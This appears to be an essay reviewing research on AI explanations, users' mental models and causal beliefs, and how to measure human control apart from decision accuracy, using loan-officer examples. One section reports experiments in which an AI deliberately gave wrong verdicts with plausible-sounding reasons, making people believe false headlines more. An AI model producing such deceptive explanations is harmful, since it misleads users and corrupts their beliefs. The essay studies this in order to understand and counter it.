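Ratings in the decision task were a poor guide to performance as well. Most people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful, although they were worse at catching its mistakes. They felt they understood it about equally well with both kinds of explanation. (These are comparisons between explanations, so they don't show that the individuals who liked the lists most made the most mistakes.)

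Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the tasks demanded different amounts of effort. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they found the lists more demanding and liked them less. When making their own decisions, they could skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. Lists that looked hard to check may have encouraged this, and may also have made the AI seem more competent.

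This is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how closely anyone studied the explanations. The photographs may also have made some mistakes easy to see. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, it displayed pictures of fries beside the churros.

Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while doing the decision task. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention than usual, and graduate students may also differ from online workers. Many said that the photographs made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often with photographs. The study is too small to overturn the online result, but it is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how an explanation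 helps them.

The proxy task fairly tests what people can work out about a system when they have to. A bank that wants to know whether its officers use that knowledge has to observe them making decisions, including on cases where the model is wrong.

### A simple formula and an odd flat

One popular idea is to make the system so simple that anyone can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. In its simplest form, the model was

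$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

Another version used six more facts, such as the distance to the subway. The researchers randomly chose which version each person used and whether that person saw its formula or only its predictions. The two versions gave almost identical predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

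In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 flats, saw its prediction and then estimated the flat's real selling price. A comparison group estimated prices without a model.

People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on the ten ordinary flats, they didn't follow the model detectably more closely than people who had the longer version with its formula hidden. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate on average than the people adjusting its predictions.

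People who saw the longer formula were the worst at predicting the model's output. This fits an experiment in which Slack, Friedler and colleagues (*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output and say how a small change to the input would affect it. Accuracy fell as the models required more calculation steps. Showing people everything about a complicated model may therefore leave them understanding it less well than if they were shown less.

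The last two flats tested whether people could spot the model's mistakes. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the short formula valued it at $1,516,000. People who could see a formula corrected this inflated figure less than people who couldn't. The other flat was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The short formula valued it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. People with any version of the model made larger errors on this flat than people with no model.

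A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the formula made the mistakes harder to correct. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. People who could predict the model well had just written down a figure that was too high, and may have stayed close to it when estimating the price.

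The other two experiments help separate these explanations. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but some people saw a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who saw no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model's mistakes less, but there was no detectable difference among those who were warned.

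People's own guesses about the model therefore can't be the whole explanation. The warning's effect is consistent with the formula distracting people, although the researchers didn't track what anyone looked at. All four experiments used one kind of model and tested members of the public, so the results may not hold for experts. An estate agent, for example, might notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat whatever else was on the screen.

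People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the unusual layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. This false belief may have helped them give a more sensible price. A prediction test would have given them lower scores on the flats where they did better.

### Feeling that one understands

People tend to overrate how well they understand the way things work, so asking users whether they understand a system may not show whether they do. Psychologists call this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked and rated their understanding again, this time lower.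 People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues. A loan officer who uses a model every day may feel that she understands it because she knows where to click and what a red bar means. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI could lead people to overestimate their understanding even more, because they may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

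A bank could use this method by asking officers to rate how well they understand the model, write down how it reaches a recommendation, and then rate themselves again. Lower second ratings would show that officers had noticed their own overconfidence. But an officer who confidently wrote a wrong explanation might not lower her rating, so someone would still have to check the explanations for errors.

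Accurate explanations can also leave people with false beliefs if they read too much into them. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people and models that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree;
- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall;
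- a map of how the prediction for one person changed with two inputs while the others stayed the same;
- a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30.

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true, but didn't give enough information to judge the other. For example, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important input, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars gave the size of each input's influence without its direction.

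People understood the bar chart and the map best, but were also most likely to read too much into them. Those who drew conclusions that an explanation didn't support were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. A loan officer could make the same mistake with a chart in which the age of a business has the longest bar. She might assume the model favours older businesses, but the chart would look the same if it favoured newer ones.

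Each kind of explanation needed its own statements, so some of the differences between explanations may reflect how tempting the statements were to believe. Outside knowledge may also have misled people. Someone who knows that a high body mass index is associated with diabetes could assume that the model links the two as well. That belief would still be unsupported, but the chart wouldn't be its only source.

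Kölmel and colleagues labelled the inputs with letters, so participants could not draw on this kind of outside knowledge. In their experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 64 students spent 30 minutes studying ten cases with counterfactual explanations, and all of them could generate as many explanations as they liked. One group had fixed settings, a second had settings that the system changed at random, and a third used sliders to control how readily each input could change in the explanations, or to exclude it.

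Afterwards, the students took a test on which inputs mattered, what the model would predict for new cases, and which change would most likely reverse a prediction. They also rated how well they understood the algorithm.

| Settings | Tested understanding (out of 10) | Felt understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.73 | 4.27 |
| Changed at random by the system | 7.67 | 3.52 |
| Chosen by the student | 7.43 | 3.05 |

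The test scores didn't differ significantly, but students with sliders rated their own understanding significantly lower than students with fixed settings did. They also reported the most frustration and mental demand. The test doesn't support the serious loss of understanding that the ratings alone would suggest. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect, because each group had only about 21 students and the model was simple enough for every group to score well.

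Kölmel and colleagues think the students with fixed settings may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, since they had the least control and felt they understood the most. Alternatively, the students may have taken the question literally. It was about how "the application's algorithm" worked, and the application with sliders was more complicated. The students with sliders could then have been right to say they understood the whole application less well, while the test covered only the model's predictions.

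### What a correct mental model is good for

A loan officer who knows that the model has no information about new jobs has a reason to ring an applicant's employer. If she knows how it treats missed payments, she can tell the applicant what would change its recommendation. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined decisions with an AI system. They identified 60 actions that participants wanted to take and 12 kinds of information they would use. For example, a doctor might want to know whether the AI had considered reasons not to give a patient a drug, and might ring a pharmacist about a recommended dose. Participants only said what they would do with a mock-up, so the interviews don't show that the information would improve their decisions.

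Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list other uses for models that people can understand. Officials can check whether a model of criminal risk uses race or a stand-in for it. Field workers can apply a simple rule in their heads. People can also work out in advance where a model will fail. The researchers did this themselves when they saw that their formula put a high price on every bathroom, and chose flats with unusually many. A bank could look for similar weaknesses in its lending model and send the affected applications to an officer with a warning.

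But users can have a correct mental model of the system and still misjudge cause and effect outside it. The price formula adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom. That figure is a poor guide to what an owner would gain by squeezing a second bathroom into a one-bedroom flat, because flats with more bathrooms also tend to be better in ways the formula leaves out.

People who see a model's rule may start using it in their own judgments. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each flat's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the model's short formula with earlier flats gave estimates closer to its predictions. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the formula and were applying it themselves. This would help them price ordinary flats but lead them to repeat the model's mistakes on unusual ones.

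Questions about a system's outputs can't detect whether users mistake predictors for causes, because the system's own behaviour determines the right answers. Suppose a loan officer knows that the model raises its estimate of default risk when an applicant has a new phone number. She can predict its recommendations and say how they would change if the number were older, but still believe that keeping an old number would make borrowers more likely to repay.

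## Whether users form true causal beliefs about the world

A causal belief about the world is a belief about what would happen in reality if something changed. An accurate explanation of a model can lead people to form a false causal belief. Suppose a model predicts whether someone earns at least £30,000 a year, and people who rent penthouses usually do. The model predicts that Tom earns less. A friend reads that the model would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. This is true of the model, but the friend might wrongly conclude that renting a penthouse would raise Tom's salary. People rent penthouses because they are well paid, so moving into one would change the model's prediction but not Tom's salary.

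### Advice for Tom

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to imagine advising Tom on how to raise his salary. The researchers chose nine factors. A master's degree and the choice between public and private employers are plausible causes of higher pay. A smart watch and an office plant seem irrelevant, while a penthouse, expensive clothes and expensive haircuts are more likely to result from higher pay. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

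In their first experiment, Tešić and Hahn randomly divided 93 people into three groups. One group was told nothing about AI. Another read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers made up the list of factors and worded every explanation the same way.

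For each factor, people answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Question | Effect of seeing the prediction | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Would you expect people with this factor to earn more? | Higher ratings | None detected |
| How confident are you in that answer? | Lower ratings | None detected |
| Would you recommend this to Tom in the hope of raising his salary? | None detected | Higher ratings |

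Tešić and Hahn detected no rise in what people expected plant owners to earn after seeing the explanations (first row). This helps to rule out the possibility that people became a little more willing to recommend a plant (last row) because they had learned from the explanations that plant owners earn more and reasonably took that correlation as some evidence of a cause. The explanations seem to have changed what people thought Tom should do without changing what they thought the factors predicted.

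The groups did not differ detectably in how strongly they recommended a degree or a change of sector. People without AI already recommended both, which left less room for the ratings to rise. The explanations affected the ratings of the other seven factors, most of which are poor ways to get a raise.

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and added a warning for half of them. In that half, people who saw explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Without the warning, explanations again raised recommendations but not expectations. With the warning, recommendations were lower and no longer detectably different from those of people who saw only the prediction.

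This is encouraging, but people gave lower recommendations for almost every factor after reading the warning. A good warning would lower recommendations for the penthouse but not for the degree. A warning that makes people doubt every cause equally is flawed in the same way as an explanation that makes people accept all advice more readily, whether right or wrong. Researchers could check for this by comparing the warning's effect on likely causes with its effect on the other factors. People may also have lowered their ratings because the warning made it obvious which answer the researchers wanted.

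### A small effect on an imperfect question

Tešić and Hahn describe the effect in the first experiment as relatively small. The group people were in accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings ($\eta^2 = 0.03$). This share is small partly because the total variation includes differences between the factors. People in every group rated a degree far above an office plant, so any difference between groups looks small by comparison.

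The 3% also shows that the statistical evidence is weaker than it seems. For the test they used, the usual formula is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{H - k + 1}{n - k}$$

where $H$ is the test result (27 for the recommendations), $k$ is the number of groups and $n$ is the number of observations. With 93 people, this gives 0.28. It gives 0.03 if $n$ is 837, the number of ratings that 93 people gave for nine factors. So the analysis appears to have treated each rating as if it came from a different person. Someone who is generous about haircuts is probably generous about clothes too, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published significance levels suggest. That the same pattern appeared in a new and larger sample is more convincing than those levels.

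A major advantage of using recommendations to measure causal belief is that they concern actions. Someone who thinks penthouses merely go with high salaries has no reason to recommend renting one as a way to earn more, so the question separates prediction from cause. It also measures what matters for agency, since a false causal belief does harm when people act on it.

But people's willingness to recommend something also depends on how much time and money it takes and on how sure they want to be. Tešić and Hahn told people to assume, for some factors, that Tom had the time and money. Even so, someone might suggest an office plant because it can't do any harm. Others may have guessed that a researcher who mentions office plants just before asking about them must think they matter. Although 0 is a sensible rating for the plant, nobody can say whether the right rating for a degree is 70 or 90.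 The ratings can show that explanations changed people's advice, but not how accurate their beliefs were before or after.

### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

Tom's advisers could see the explanation while they answered. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested whether people keep using what they learned from explanations after the explanations are removed.

In the first study, 607 members of the public played an investment game. In each round, participants had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as how patient and competitive the borrower was. They could keep the money or invest it, which returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay, so every choice participants made was either right or wrong.

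Participants made ten decisions alone, then twenty with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then the original ten again without help. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw coloured bars showing how far each trait had raised or lowered it. Nobody found out during the game which borrowers had repaid.

Predictions alone had no detectable lasting effect on how people weighed the traits, but the bars increased the weight people later gave to competitiveness, as a bad sign, by 149% and to patience, as a good sign, by 59%. People had leaned towards both beliefs from the start. They had relied most on agreeableness, which the bars showed to be almost irrelevant. They relied on it less while they could see the bars, but went back to it afterwards.

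The explanations also made people's decisions worse:

| Share of decisions that were right | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The main problem was with the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The model had already accounted for competitiveness, so people who marked these borrowers down for it again counted the trait twice. Each bar in the explanations described the model accurately enough, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it and kept applying that conclusion when they no longer had the model.

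In the second study, 153 German property professionals estimated prices per square metre for flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. They priced eight flats alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and each feature's contribution in euros. Before and after pricing these flats, they used sliders to enter how many euros each feature added to or subtracted from the price.

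On average, the professionals' beliefs about a feature moved by €166 without AI, €165 with predictions and €299 with explanations. Those who saw explanations moved towards the model's figures. Bauer and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the model's figure when they formed their final belief, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it:

| Confidence in the first belief | The model's figure had the opposite sign | The model's figure had the same sign |
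|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference in the top row could be due to chance, but the one in the bottom row is large. Confident experts accepted explanations that agreed with them as readily as unsure experts did, but mostly disregarded explanations that contradicted them. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency of people to accept evidence more easily when it supports what they already think.

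Calling this resistance a bias may be too harsh. A property agent who has sold flats for twenty years has good reason to distrust a model in which balconies lower prices. Her resistance is a bias only if her confidence is unjustified, which the study didn't establish. The study also defines agreement loosely. An agent who thinks a balcony adds €50 counts as confirmed by a model that estimates €2,000, because both figures are positive. The investment game is better evidence of bias, because people in it strengthened a belief about competitive borrowers and made more mistakes as a result.

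### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

At the end of the second study, each professional priced one more flat, without AI, in Chemnitz. This is a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. Their average estimates per square metre were:

| What they had seen earlier | Few Green voters in the district | Many Green voters in the district |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 |
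| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the model had added about €652 for a high share of Green voters and subtracted about €613 for a low one, a gap of €1,265. Professionals who had seen these figures put the gap in Chemnitz at €2,952, more than twice as large. They had applied a pattern from two rich western cities to Chemnitz, where nobody had shown that it held. The exact size of the Chemnitz gap is uncertain because each person priced only one flat and the evidence for districts with many Green voters is weak. Bauer and colleagues detected no difference in how close the groups came to the real Chemnitz prices.

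The share of Green voters could predict flat prices without causing them. For example, young professionals might both vote Green and bid up prices. If so, persuading the neighbours to vote Green would not make a flat more valuable. But the sliders asked how much a feature contributes to the price, and an expert could answer that correctly while thinking only of prediction. The study therefore shows that explanations can leave lasting beliefs and that people may apply them in the wrong place, but not that anyone mistook Green voters for a cause. A follow-up could ask what would happen to a flat's price if the neighbours changed their votes and nothing else changed.

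### When a language model gives the reason

The explanations for Tom were about a model, and the mistake was to read them as claims about the world. A chatbot's explanations, however, usually are claims about the world. If someone asks a chatbot why defaults rose last year, it will name causes, some of which may be false.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot arguing that vaccine production is the main cause of the climate crisis. The chatbot might mention freeze-drying and other manufacturing processes. A reader who checked would find that manufacturers do use these processes, but there is no evidence that they contribute significantly to emissions.

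Their experiment used news headlines. The 589 participants rated how true each of 20 headlines was, from 1 to 5, then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong on purpose. Some people saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an earlier version of the paper, report these effects on the ratings:

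| | False headline that the AI called true | True headline that the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

A mistake with a bad reason therefore did more harm than a mistake with no reason. People who trusted AI less or did better on a test of careful thinking were not detectably better at resisting the reasons. People's belief in false headlines rose less when the reason, even if true, would not have proved the verdict. This made no detectable difference for true headlines.

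The title's claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones is less secure. Danry and colleagues had not planned that comparison. They measured how far ratings moved in either direction, and people who already leaned towards the right answer had less room to move when the AI agreed with them. The group's project page, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, also lists a paper whose title describes deceptive systems as "just as convincing" as honest ones.

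The same group had earlier tried replacing explanations with questions. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared three conditions, in which the AI judged a statement's logic and explained its judgement, turned the explanation into a question for the person to answer, or gave no feedback. MIT Media Lab reports that, among 210 participants, those who got questions were the best at recognising logically flawed statements and were also keener to check the information elsewhere.

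Questions might also help with causal mistakes, such as the flawed argument that renting a penthouse will raise your pay because penthouse renters earn more. A system could ask Tom's friend whether a high salary might be the reason people rent penthouses. But whoever writes the question has to know where the flaw is. If a system asked a loan officer whether collection calls might be driving borrowers to default, it would push her towards the wrong answer. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guide that recommends the technique, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their actual users.

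Neither experiment measured causal beliefs. A person can rate a headline as true or notice a gap in an argument without having any view on what would happen if someone intervened. Researchers would have to ask people about causes before and after the conversation to find out how a chatbot affects their causal beliefs.

### Asking about causes

The most direct method is an intervention question, which asks what would happen if someone changed one thing. It works best next to a question about prediction. Take the new phone numbers that predict default without causing it, and suppose that 10% of all the bank's borrowers default but 20% of those with a new number do. A researcher could ask a loan officer:

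- Out of 100 borrowers who have a new number, how many will default?
- If the bank gave new numbers to 100 borrowers chosen at random, how many would default?

The right answers are 20 and 10. An officer who answers 20 to both questions knows the correlation but mistakes it for a cause. One who answers 10 to both has never noticed the correlation but has a true causal belief. The error on the second question is the distance between the officer's answer and the true value of $P(\text{default} \mid do(\text{new number}))$, so the first officer is wrong by 10 borrowers in 100. Unlike a recommendation to Tom, the answer doesn't depend on costs.

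Researchers can also ask users counterfactual questions about the world instead of the model's output. For example, if a borrower got a reminder and paid on time, would she have paid without it? People find such questions natural, and these questions come up whenever someone asks who was to blame. They are harder to score because even a perfect experiment may not reveal the answer.

Suppose the bank sends reminders at random, and 50% of borrowers pay on time with a reminder and 40% without. The reminder helps on average, but the experiment doesn't show which borrowers it helped. If reminders never cause anyone to pay late, then 40 of every 50 borrowers who paid on time after a reminder, or 80%, would have done so anyway. If reminders annoy some people into paying late, the share could be lower. It could even be zero, if the 50% who would pay on time with a reminder and the 40% who would pay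 on time without one are entirely different people. Since the share could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, a researcher could fairly mark an answer of 95% as wrong, but not one of 60%.

### Scoring a diagram

People can also draw what they believe, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A diagram shows how several beliefs fit together, including ones the researcher might not have thought to ask about. In a simplified version of the bank, suppose job loss causes both new phone numbers and missed payments, missed payments cause collection calls, and nothing else affects anything. An officer draws three arrows:

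| Arrow | True diagram | Officer's diagram | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss → missed payments | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Job loss → new number | Yes | No | Missing |
| New number → missed payments | No | Yes | Added |
| Missed payments → collection calls | Yes | Drawn the other way round | Reversed |

The missing, added and reversed arrows total 3. Statisticians call this count the structural Hamming distance, and 0 is a perfect score. Four items form six pairs, and each pair can be wrong only once, so the worst score is 6.

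An officer who handed in a blank page would also score 3, because she would miss all three arrows. But she would behave differently from the other officer, who wrongly thinks the bank could reduce missed payments by stopping its calls and persuading people to keep their old numbers. The officer with the blank page has no ideas about how to reduce them.

A score based on interventions comes closer to measuring what matters. Four items make 12 possible questions of the form "if someone changed this, would that change?" In the true diagram, the answer is yes for four of them, including whether job loss leads to collection calls, which it does through missed payments. The officer's diagram implies yes for only one of these four, and wrongly implies yes for two of the other eight. She therefore gets 7 out of 12 right, while the blank page gets 8 because it implies no for every question.

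That result has the same cause as the high accuracy of a model that never predicts reoffending. When most things don't affect each other, denying every connection is usually right. Researchers should therefore report the share of real effects a person finds separately from the share of unreal effects they believe in. Both rates are 25% for the officer and 0% for the blank page. Researchers could also ask only about things the bank can change. The bank can't prevent job losses, but it can stop making calls, and the officer is wrong about what that would do.

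Diagrams are also an imperfect measure of what users believe. An officer who knows that job loss leads to calls may draw an arrow directly from one to the other. If the effect is indirect, this counts as an added arrow, even though her belief is true. Clearly telling users to leave out indirect effects would help, but whether an effect is direct depends on which items the researcher included in the diagram. Arrows also don't show how large an effect is. Someone who thinks job loss slightly raises the risk of a missed payment draws the same arrow as someone who thinks it makes a missed payment certain.

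### Studies without an answer key

Calculating any of these scores requires knowing the truth, which the simplified bank example defined. Researchers can do the same in an experiment by inventing a world, such as one with a fictional disease whose causes they choose. They then know the right answer to every question, including the counterfactual ones, and participants can't have learned the answers elsewhere.

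The results may not carry over to real decisions. People have no long-held beliefs about a fictional disease, and in Bauer and colleagues' study, experts' confident beliefs were the most resistant to contradiction. An invented setting could therefore make people look easier to correct or mislead than they are. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as much effect on topics people know little about, but they haven't tested this.

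In real fields, there may be no answer key for users' causal beliefs. Tešić and Hahn classed expensive clothes as a result of high pay, but a well-cut suit might also help someone in a job interview. A randomised trial can settle such a question, but few banks have tested all their officers' causal beliefs this way. Asking experts is cheaper, but they may disagree. Researchers can keep only the causal links that nearly all experts accept, but this favours facts that everyone already knows, and an AI system can do little to improve or worsen users' beliefs about those. Alternatively, they can score each user's causal diagram against every expert's and report the range. If officers who receive explanations score worse than those who don't, whichever expert's diagram is used, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect that finding.

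Even an answer key for simple facts can contain mistakes. The 2024 version of the headline study also used trivia, and its example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The AI's reply, labeled deceptive, correctly says that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Anyone persuaded by this reply would have counted as deceived. The mistake occurred even though five researchers had independently checked the explanations, but it doesn't affect the figures for headlines.

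Without a full key, a study can still measure calibration, which is whether people are as sure as they ought to be. This takes only a few questions that will get an answer. Suppose the bank plans to test ten changes in randomly chosen branches, such as fewer calls or earlier reminders. Beforehand, each officer states the probability $p$ that a change will reduce defaults. Once the results are in, her score is the average of

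$$(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the change worked and 0 if it didn't. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. An officer who was 90% sure that stopping the calls would help gets 0.81 for that question when it doesn't, while one who said 50% gets 0.25. The score rewards both knowledge and honesty about its limits. To look at calibration alone, researchers can check whether about 70% of the changes that officers rated at 70% did work, which takes many more than ten forecasts. Someone who answers 50% to everything can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing, so a study should report both.

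Researchers can also check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other, which requires no outside facts. An officer who draws an arrow from new numbers to missed payments, then says that giving people new numbers would make no difference to their payments, must be wrong in one of those answers. An officer must also be wrong if she says that job loss causes missed payments and missed payments cause calls, but that more job losses would leave the number of calls unchanged, unless she can name something that cancels out the effect. If officers who have had explanations for a month contradict themselves more than officers who haven't, the explanations have probably confused them. But this check can't establish that an officer's beliefs are true, because one who wrongly believes that calls cause defaults would get a perfect score if all her answers fit that belief.

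Tešić and Hahn's experiments suggest another way to test causal beliefs, which works even when nobody knows the true causes. Tešić and Hahn controlled what people learned, and the explanations contained no evidence that any factor causes higher pay. So if an explanation made people more willing to recommend an office plant to raise pay, that change was unjustified, whether or not plants have that effect. The same approach would work at a bank. Researchers could show randomly chosen loan officers an explanation that mentions new phone numbers, then ask all the officers what would happen if borrowers kept their old ones. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the explanation changed causal beliefs without good reason.

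## Separating agency from performance in one study

A loan officer can make better decisions with an AI system while losing control over them or forming a false belief about cause and effect. A bank can measure decision quality, control and causal understanding in one study, but only if the design can distinguish a change in one from a change in another.

### From equal scores to different officers

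The argument for measuring agency separately has five steps:

1. A performance score compares decisions with a standard that an evaluator chose, such as repayment or profit.
2. The score depends on what people decided and what happened next, not on how they reached the decision.
3. Someone who weighs every case and someone who accepts every recommendation can do equally well by that standard.
4. They then get the same score, although only one of them was deciding.
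5. The score therefore can't show whether a person had agency.

The choice of standard can determine whether an overseer's decision counts as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider counts a selection as fair if each minority group's success rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. But the person overseeing the system may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such figures. Letting the selection stand would therefore be a mistake by the provider's standard, but perhaps not under the law.

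Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should generally score people's decisions by the same rule they use to reward those people. If a bank pays officers for every loan repaid but researchers score them on profit, the researchers will mark down an officer for approving a safe but unprofitable loan, even though the bank pays officers to approve such loans.

A better standard would fix these problems but not the main one, which is that two officers who make the same decisions get the same score even under a perfect standard.

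Aor score can still be evidence of control. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 files and an officer gets 88 right with its help, she must have overruled it at least eight times and been right more often than not, so she can't have been rubber-stamping. If she gets 80 right, the score isn't evidence either way.

### Two objections

Some people would accept this argument but reply that control matters only where it improves results. On their view, if two systems lead to equally good loans, the bank and its borrowers have no reason to care how much of the thinking a person did. That is probably true of calculating compound interest.

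Anyone who values control because they think it improves results still has to measure it separately to find out whether it does. They also need more than a sample of ordinary cases. Suppose the model misjudges seasonal businesses, which make up 1% of applications. A random sample of 50 files has about a 60% chance of containing none, so officers who would catch the mistake could easily get the same score as officers who wouldn't.

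The view is also hard to apply when no outside standard exists, as with the woman's decision about a job in another city.

Lawmakers may be willing to accept worse results to keep people in control. The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, names over-reliance on AI but no other psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest one could read this as a choice to put human autonomy first, even if that means occasional human error. A study can estimate how much worse the results would be, but it can't settle whether autonomy is worth the difference.

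The other objection is that agency measures lower people's scores for taking good advice. Many do, including the unique human contribution, which falls when an officer sensibly follows a much better model. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar danger in the AI Act, which could encourage providers to design systems that make people doubt good output. The resulting mistakes would harm both the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about.

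The objection doesn't apply to a measure that covers both right and wrong advice. If an AI is right 95% of the time, an officer who accepts 95% of its recommendations can still get full marks, as long as the 5% she rejects are the wrong ones. Such a measure is fair only if she can recognise the AI's mistakes from the file.

### How a better AI creates a false trade-off

When the AI is better than the user, deferring to it raises performance and lowers most measures of control. Take the officer who was right on 70 of 100 files alone, while her AI was right on 80. The AI was right and she was wrong on 20 files, and the reverse was true on 10. Suppose she gives way at random in a share $s$ of those 30 disagreements:

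$$\text{files right} = 70 + 20s - 10s = 70 + 10s$$

$$\text{share of disagreements in which she keeps her answer} = 1 - s$$

An interface that only raises $s$ from 0.3 to 0.8 improves her score from 73 to 78 and lowers the share of answers she keeps from 70% to 20%. The researchers might report that control reduces accuracy, when they have found only that the AI was more accurate than she was. If she had been right on 80 files and the AI on 70, the same interface would have lowered both figures, and control and accuracy would have seemed positively correlated.

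One way to break this link is to choose test files on which people alone and the AI are equally accurate. Deferring to the AI at random then does not change average accuracy, so an improvement means people could tell good advice from bad. Researchers must match the files before the study. If they instead drop participants until the groups have equal final scores, they undo the random assignment, because the people left in one group may be unusually skilled or sceptical. Matching also works only on average, since an officer who is more accurate than the AI still does better by ignoring it.

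Researchers can also plant errors by reversing some of the AI's correct recommendations. If they choose the files at random for each person, every file appears with correct advice for some people and wrong advice for others. The difficulty of the files then can't explain why people answer differently when the advice is wrong. But real models make mistakes in patterns, so random reversals may be easier or harder to spot than the errors officers encounter at work.

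Researchers can also use choices that have no external right answer. Suppose a loan officer has money for one more loan and two applicants look equally safe, but one would create more jobs and the other is starting a first business. Deferring to the AI can't improve accuracy here, but researchers can check whether the officer's choice fits the priorities she stated earlier.

For choices like this, researchers can also randomise the direction of the advice, letting a coin decide which applicant the AI recommends. For applicants A and B,

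$$\text{influence} = P(\text{chooses A} \mid \text{AI recommends A}) - P(\text{chooses A} \mid \text{AI recommends B})$$

This distinguishes being influenced by the AI from merely agreeing with it, which the unique human contribution can't do. Four extreme officers illustrate what each measure detects. The unique human contribution in this table is measured on ordinary files where the AI is right.

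| Officer | Unique human contribution | Influence of randomised advice | Right advice accepted | Planted errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Reads each file and judges it correctly | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | −1 | 0% | 100% |

No single column is enough to identify the careful officer, because she looks like the coin-tosser on influence and like the contrarian on planted errors.

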